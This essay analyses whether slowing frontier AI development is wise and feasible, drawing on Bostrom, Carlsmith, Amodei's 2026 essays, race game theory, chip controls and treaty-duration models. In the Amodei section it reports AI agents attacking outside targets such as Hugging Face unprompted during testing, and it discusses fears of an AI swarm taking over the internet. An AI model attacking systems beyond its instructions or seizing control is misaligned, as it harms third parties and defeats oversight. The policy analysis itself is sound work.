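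Carlsmith, replying to Bostrom, accepts that delay would do harm but thinks it would do less than Bostrom suggests. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths and catastrophes, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

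The exact condition for waiting another year is

(1 − m) × (1 − risk next year) > 1 − risk now

where m is the yearly background risk. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. If people care only about reaching a safe launch, and success removes the background risk, the best delay depends heavily on m.

| Yearly background risk | Best delay |
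|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's rate of individual death) | None |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's rate of individual death) | 10 years |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith's rate for other existential catastrophes) | 29 years |

Bostrom gets an annual death rate of 2.5% by assuming that people have 40 years of life left on average and spreading their deaths evenly over that time. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, and for short delays he is right, because most people alive today are not near death. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. Over several decades, the rate would rise as those people aged.

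The larger disagreement is about whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he warns in a forum version of the paper that other factors also affect which timeline is best overall. Carlsmith gives future people great weight, which is why the 0.1% rate matters so much to him.

He does not conclude that the world should wait 29 years. Safety research would probably run into diminishing returns, and he doubts that governments could keep up a pause for decades. He also objects to demanding near-certainty before AI development resumes. If the remaining risk is 1% and hardly falling, each further year of waiting may do more harm than good. Rather than a single pause, he prefers repeated checks at each new level, much like an adaptive speed limit.

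### Where the effects differ

A slowdown would probably help most with alignment and with laws that take years to write. A parliament drafting rules on digital minds or on support for displaced workers could finish before the next generation of AI changed the problem. But if some existing AI systems have interests that deserve protection, they may be mistreated until the rules on digital minds take effect.

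A slowdown would do least to reduce the misuse of models that people can already download. Criminals would keep those models and learn to use them better. This is a state risk, meaning that it accumulates over time, and it could grow during a frontier slowdown as more people gained access. Carlsmith notes that AI may raise the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe faster than defences improve, which would make waiting more dangerous. He sees this as one argument that any pause should come earlier, before dangerous biological skills spread.

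Slowing AI could either reduce or increase the concentration of power. It would give legislators more time to write limits on who may control powerful AI. Within one country, a regulator can stop or approve AI projects without owning any, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. Carlsmith worries more about international restraint. Rival governments may not trust a neutral inspector with their technical secrets. They could get around this by merging development into a single project, or one dominant country could impose the rules by force. Policing research ideas as well as computer chips could also require frightening levels of surveillance.

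Forethought expects longer AI timelines to give societies more time to address other challenges, but also to leave authoritarian countries in control of more of the future. A slowdown could therefore make an AI takeover less likely but a lasting dictatorship more likely.

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits, and the delay would hurt some people more than others. Old and seriously ill people have the most to lose from slower medical progress, while young and healthy people can more easily wait for a safer launch. Bostrom points out that people who are poor or miserable may also reasonably accept more risk for a better life. The design of the slowdown matters too, because a pause that sends all computing power to customers would improve services at first but leave little for safety research.

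### Share prices and debt

A slowdown could also start a crisis in financial markets. Companies that borrow to build data centres are betting that better models will bring in much more revenue. If those models come years later than expected, the companies will still owe interest while their chips age.

Share prices could fall as soon as investors believed a slowdown was coming, well before companies lost any revenue. Pension funds and lenders with no direct role in AI might lose money too.

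A government busy with a financial crisis would have less time to prepare for the challenges it had hoped to delay. But disappointing profits could cause such a crisis even without a slowdown, and several more years of borrowing might make it worse. A limit that regulators announce early and tighten gradually would give companies a chance to refinance their debts, unlike a sudden ban after an accident.

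### One lever and several targets

The economist Jan Tinbergen gave a general reason why one measure rarely solves several problems. Under Tinbergen's rule, a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. For example, a central bank that has only an interest rate cannot choose both the inflation rate and the exchange rate. Each target acts as an equation and each instrument as an unknown, and one unknown cannot normally satisfy two different equations.

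Suppose alignment researchers need the next major AI system to arrive 12 months later than planned. Parliament needs a 36-month delay to set up income support for people who will lose their jobs, and hospitals want better diagnostic tools now. A 12-month delay would leave parliament two years short. A 36-month delay would give parliament enough time, but hospitals would wait two years longer than the alignment researchers need.

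A government can remove the conflict between these needs by using other policies alongside the slowdown. If it expands an existing benefits office, income support might be ready in 12 months. If it exempts narrow medical systems from the slowdown, hospitals won't have to wait for them. The 12-month delay then only has to meet the needs of alignment research.

Under Tinbergen's rule, hitting several targets exactly requires at least as many independent policies as targets. A single policy can still improve many outcomes at once if they all benefit from the same change. Slowing AI might do this for alignment, lawmaking and job losses. But one policy can't improve every outcome when the targets conflict. International restraint, for example, can make a takeover less likely but concentrate power. Even problems that all benefit from delay will need delays of different lengths, so a slowdown will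 leave some of them only partly solved.

### Protective technologies first

Bostrom has argued since the early 2000s for "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall pace.

Suppose AI that can help design a pathogen arrives in month 24, but defences such as screening DNA orders and installing better air filters in public buildings will not be ready until month 36.

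| Policy | Threat arrives | Defences ready | Months without defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Everything at half speed | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| AI at half speed, defences at their usual pace | 48 | 36 | 0 |
| AI at its usual pace, defences 50% faster | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Slowing AI and the defences equally doubles the dangerous period. Slowing only AI closes the gap between them if the defences do not depend on new AI. Speeding up the defences also closes it, without making patients and businesses wait for better AI.

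Protective technologies, like extra response capacity, seldom depend on rivals' cooperation, and air filters are useful even if AI never leads to the feared attack.

But researchers cannot always separate protective work from dangerous work. A model that finds software flaws can help both the engineers who fix them and criminals. Companies can partly address this by giving defenders access first. Alignment research can make AI safer to use but also more obedient to a would-be dictator. Gan notes that outsiders can more easily tell whether a company is training a model or serving customers than whether it is doing safety or capability research. A subsidy for safety work could therefore fund faster AI progress.

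Some challenges have no obvious protective technology. Air filters can reduce the danger from a pathogen, but no comparable device prevents a coup or decides what rights a digital mind should have. Those problems need laws and agreements, which take time. A government can also fund defences only against threats it knows about, whereas slowing AI would also delay unforeseen threats that depend on new capabilities.

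## Whether AI development can be slowed, and what happens if a slowdown fails

The case for slowing AI also depends on someone being able to slow it and keep it slow. AI capability may be a single driver, but rival companies and governments are pushing it forward, and none of them controls the others.

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, argued in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought a ban on the harmful ones would also deprive people of much that they want, and he expected any separation to break down before long. "For progress there is no cure," he concluded, and he put his hopes in a long series of small, sensible decisions.

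AI fits this description well, since protective and dangerous research often overlap. But von Neumann's argument is stronger against sorting technologies than against slowing them, because useful and harmful technologies that have to be developed together can still be developed later. Governments have also held back the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, although the physics is in textbooks, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can count.

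### From "untenable" to "we must"

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began 2026 close to von Neumann's position. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the recipe was too simple, since powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He also argued that if every company in the democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to make them stop.

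Amodei later proposed, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compulsory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. By September he wanted to slow the improvement of the models themselves, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, during testing at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, where developers store and share code. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

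He also thought extra time had become more valuable. In his view, slowing down in 2023 to study that year's weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work with current models could greatly reduce the danger.

Both reasons concern the risk and how the time would be used. Neither makes a rival government more willing to cooperate, and the lack of such cooperation had been his main objection in January. His plan addresses that objection in stages. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace. Finally, governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He still rejected a halt, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described stopping or pausing AI development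 as infeasible and undesirable.

### Who agreed, and to what

Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that, before Amodei's call for a slowdown, Anthropic had raised the idea of slowing or suspending development in June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. A few days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

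Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed the essay within hours but committed themselves to little. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators and, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

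Critics saw a commercial motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Limits on the pace of development can favour companies that are already ahead, and Anthropic also wants the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. But such limits would also restrict Anthropic more than a company far behind it. A company's interest in a policy is a reason to check its argument carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. If the company accepted a disadvantage that its competitors did not, that would be better evidence of its sincerity.

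Cooperation between competitors also creates a legal problem. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the problem, because companies would not have to agree among themselves.

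### Talks with China

ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with rival governments by how hard they would be to reach. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Only the speed limit acts on the driver. The ban would deal with one challenge without delaying the others.

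Amodei compares a speed limit on AI development to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because satellites could count missile silos but can't detect an improvement in an algorithm.

The United States and China have begun work on much less than this, and none of it limits how fast either country develops AI. After a summit in September, they set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has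 a new front* (December 2026) notes that he gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

### What companies had done by December 2026

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, showing optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed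 it but called it only "a start".

Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in outside evaluators. The evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but a later limit on its pace would be hard to enforce without people who can see what the companies are doing.

On 30 November Amodei announced two measures that affect the pace. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

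The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the second measure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that Anthropic is six model generations away from the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Both totals are upper limits, because a company can keep doing research with its older models while it waits.

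The waiting period is a small version of Gan's rule that research should use only older AI. It therefore lengthens every gap between challenges, which the six-week delay does not. But Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait unilaterally, and METR had recently found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the previous year.

### Slowing down alone

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. He sides with people who want AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Anthropic has argued against stopping unilaterally. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

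A leader can still slow down for as long as its lead lasts, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Estimates of how long a lead might last differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. The follower at first gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader's methods, but it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

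Restraint by one country can also make the world less safe. In this model, if the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling and the rule about older AI both lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance. Both rules slow the leader most at high capability, which is when a less careful follower can catch up.

### When holding back is stable

Carlsmith explains the strategic problem with a race between two countries to build superintelligence. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if one country rushes alone, 60% if its rival builds superintelligence first, and 10% if neither rushes.

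Governments also care who leads the world afterwards. Suppose each country values survival under its own leadership at 1 and extinction at 0. If neither country rushes, the value of the outcome to each is halfway between the value of its own leadership and that of its rival's. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives the expected value for one country.

| | Rival's leadership worth 0.5 | Rival's leadership worth 0 |
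|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| It rushes alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does, yet both do better if neither rushes than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither country can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something enforces it.

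In the left-hand column, a country should still rush if its rival rushes, but hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but may each be tempted to leave and chase a hare. Mutual restraint is stable here because neither side gains by breaking it. With Carlsmith's risks, the game switches between the two kinds when the rival's leadership is worth a ninth as much to the country as its own.

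A stag hunt still requires trust. In the left-hand column, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because two governments that each expect the other to cheat will both rush.

Going slowly must also reduce the risk of extinction a lot. If it left a 40% risk instead of 10%, mutual restraint would be worth only 0.45, and the left-hand column would become a prisoner's dilemma too. Conversely, if two rushed projects together raised the risk above about 74%, holding back would be better even against a rival that rushed.

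All of this assumes that both governments believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a government that doubts the danger may rush regardless and may not even want an agreement. With no risk of extinction, and the rival's leadership worth 0.5, a country would get 0.75 whether both rushed or neither did, so it would gain nothing from a treaty. Evidence about the risk could therefore help bring about an agreement as much as inspections could.

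### Why enforcement centres on chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, an ingredient somewhat like enriched uranium. The chips are expensive and come from a supply chain with few producers. Inspectors can look for the buildings that house them and the electricity they use, whereas a new algorithm is harder to detect because it can be sent by email. Dividing a training run among many small sites would make it harder to find but would take at least as many chips.

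Controlling chips alone would slow AI progress but not stop it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If the computing power used for training also grows fourfold a year, the combined gain is twelvefold a year. If that computing power were frozen, the gain would be threefold a year, and five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate would take about eleven.

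Chip controls work well for managing the pace of AI development, but they do little to favor beneficial uses over harmful ones, since the same chips can train a model for drug discovery or for hacking.

### A draft treaty

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence built with anything like current methods an extreme danger. The United States and China would lead a coalition, which would set limits according to the number of calculations in a training run:

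- above 10^24, the coalition would prohibit the run;
- between 10^22 and 10^24, it would have to approve and monitor the run;
- below 10^22, developers could do as they liked.

Several models from 2025 already exceeded the upper limit. People could still use existing AI, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared chips. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against countries that refused to comply, and could go on to disrupt their AI projects.

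The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They propose it because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. If that amount keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then after a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10^22 calculations could match what a prohibited run of 10^24 would have achieved at the start of that period. Eventually home computers might be enough. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which would be manageable if only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

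Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but they argue that it would also address mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability. People who don't worry about misalignment could therefore support it too. Their proposed treaty reflects the optimistic view of a common cause, that acting on one driver can address several crises at once.

A halt to AI development would prevent new challenges that depend on more capable models, but it would do less about the job losses and cyberattacks that existing models already make possible. It might ease one country's fear that a rival will make a breakthrough, but create disputes over whether countries are hiding chips.

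The treaty's breadth could make it harder to end. Leaders might refuse to lift the restrictions until they had dealt with unemployment and concentrated power as well as alignment, so the halt would last as long as the slowest of these problems took to resolve.

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. They expected delay to weaken the plan, because chips would spread and algorithms would improve. They accepted that the treaty would give governments new powers over researchers and data centres, but thought an unrestricted race would concentrate power more.

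### How long an agreement can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long two rival countries would voluntarily keep a pause in AI development. Each can comply or secretly continue. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating but cost no more than either country gains from the agreement.

In the main example, a country gets 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. These values give the lowest rate of monitoring that deters cheating, measured by how many times a month it would on average expose a country that was cheating:

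ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / response window = 0.383 / response window

The response window is how long the other country has to restart its own programme before it loses its lead. Given the assumed costs, neither country will pay for a rate above 0.0556 a month. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

The window starts at 12 months, the time the follower needs to catch up, and shrinks as computing power grows. After 18.9 months, it falls below 6.9 months and the agreement no longer holds.

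| Version of the agreement | Lasts until month |
|---|---|
| Standard assumptions | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so under the standard assumptions that agreement would never begin either. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any in the table.

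The dates depend on invented values, and the model also assumes a prisoner's dilemma. If the game is instead a stag hunt, complying is worth more than successful cheating, so the logarithm is negative and a country that trusts its rival needs no deterrent. Inspections would then serve mainly to maintain trust.

### When a pause ends suddenly

If an agreement to slow AI development collapses, the race that follows may be worse than the one it interrupted, because companies could then use the chips and ideas that had built up while it was in force. Carlsmith lists this among the ways restraint could do harm.

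Gan's equations for the pace of progress show how much the length of the pause matters. This table uses the five challenges from the earlier example. Companies pause before the first challenge and then return to full effort, and computing power keeps growing during the pause.

| Length of pause | Months from restart to first challenge | Months from restart to last | Months between first and last |
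|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 18.0 | 8.3 |
| 1 year | 5.5 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In the last row, after a five-year pause, all five challenges arrive within a month of the restart. That is too pessimistic, because few companies would keep doubling their computing power for five years if they could not use it to train better models. If the agreement also froze computing power, and nobody developed better methods during the pause, the challenges would be as far apart as they would have been without the pause.

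Climate researchers have studied a similar danger, which they call termination shock. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with fine particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide from emissions stays for centuries. Suppose emissions would warm the world by 0.3°C a decade, and spraying cancels this for 50 years. If the spraying then stops, most of the 1.5°C of warming it had offset could arrive within a decade or two, several times as fast as the original warming.

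*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), by Andy Parker and Peter Irvine, argues that governments could make such a shock unlikely. They could keep backup equipment, and after an interruption they would have some months to resume spraying before temperatures rose much. They could also end the programme gradually.

A gradual end would also suit an AI pause. Regulators could raise the limit on training in small steps, and stop if a new challenge appeared. But resuming a pause, unlike resuming the spraying, would not undo a lapse, because a new agreement cannot take back a more capable model once other companies have copied it. On the other hand, governments can stop chips from accumulating, while carbon dioxide builds up for as long as people emit it.

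An AI agreement is also likely to collapse at a bad time. Governments abandon treaties when they distrust each other, perhaps during a war or a trade dispute, and officials who were already busy would then face several challenges.

### Relying on one lever

If a slowdown that protects people from many challenges fails, they are exposed to all of them. Suppose five challenges will each become a crisis unless something prevents it. A slowdown has a 70% chance of holding, and if it holds, it prevents all five. Alternatively, a government could take five separate measures, each with an independent 70% chance of preventing a different one of the crises.

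| | Average number of crises | Chance of none | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown only | 1.5 | 70% | 30% |
| Five separate measures | 1.5 | 17% | 16% |
| Both | 0.45 | 75% | 5% |

The slowdown and the separate measures prevent the same number of crises on average. The slowdown is much more likely to prevent them all, but it is also nearly twice as likely to leave three or more crises, which is a serious disadvantage for a society that can handle only two at once. Doing both removes most of this disadvantage, because the separate measures can still work if the slowdown fails.

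In practice the measures would not be fully independent, because a sudden race could overload the officials in charge of all five. People might also trust the slowdown and neglect the separate measures. If a parliament postponed its law on income support, and companies then resumed at full speed with four times the computing power, the country would be worse off than if there had been no slowdown.

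Supporters of restraint reply that even a partial or temporary slowdown would be worth having, and Carlsmith thinks it could make a significant difference. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race and 27% if they agree to a 12-month mutual pause with safety research. That pause would end well before the agreement stopped holding, at 18.9 months.

Most of this benefit depends on assumptions about safety research and about what happens afterwards. One of the model's assumptions is that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced level, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. On that assumption, a 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7%. If the follower's AI instead remains dangerous until it reaches the same level, the pause lowers the risk only to 79%.

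The time gained from an agreement to slow AI development is more certain to help with work that lasts. DNA screening, repaired software and a law on income support all remain in place if the agreement breaks down after a year and a half, so governments that expect it to break down have good reason to complete that work first.
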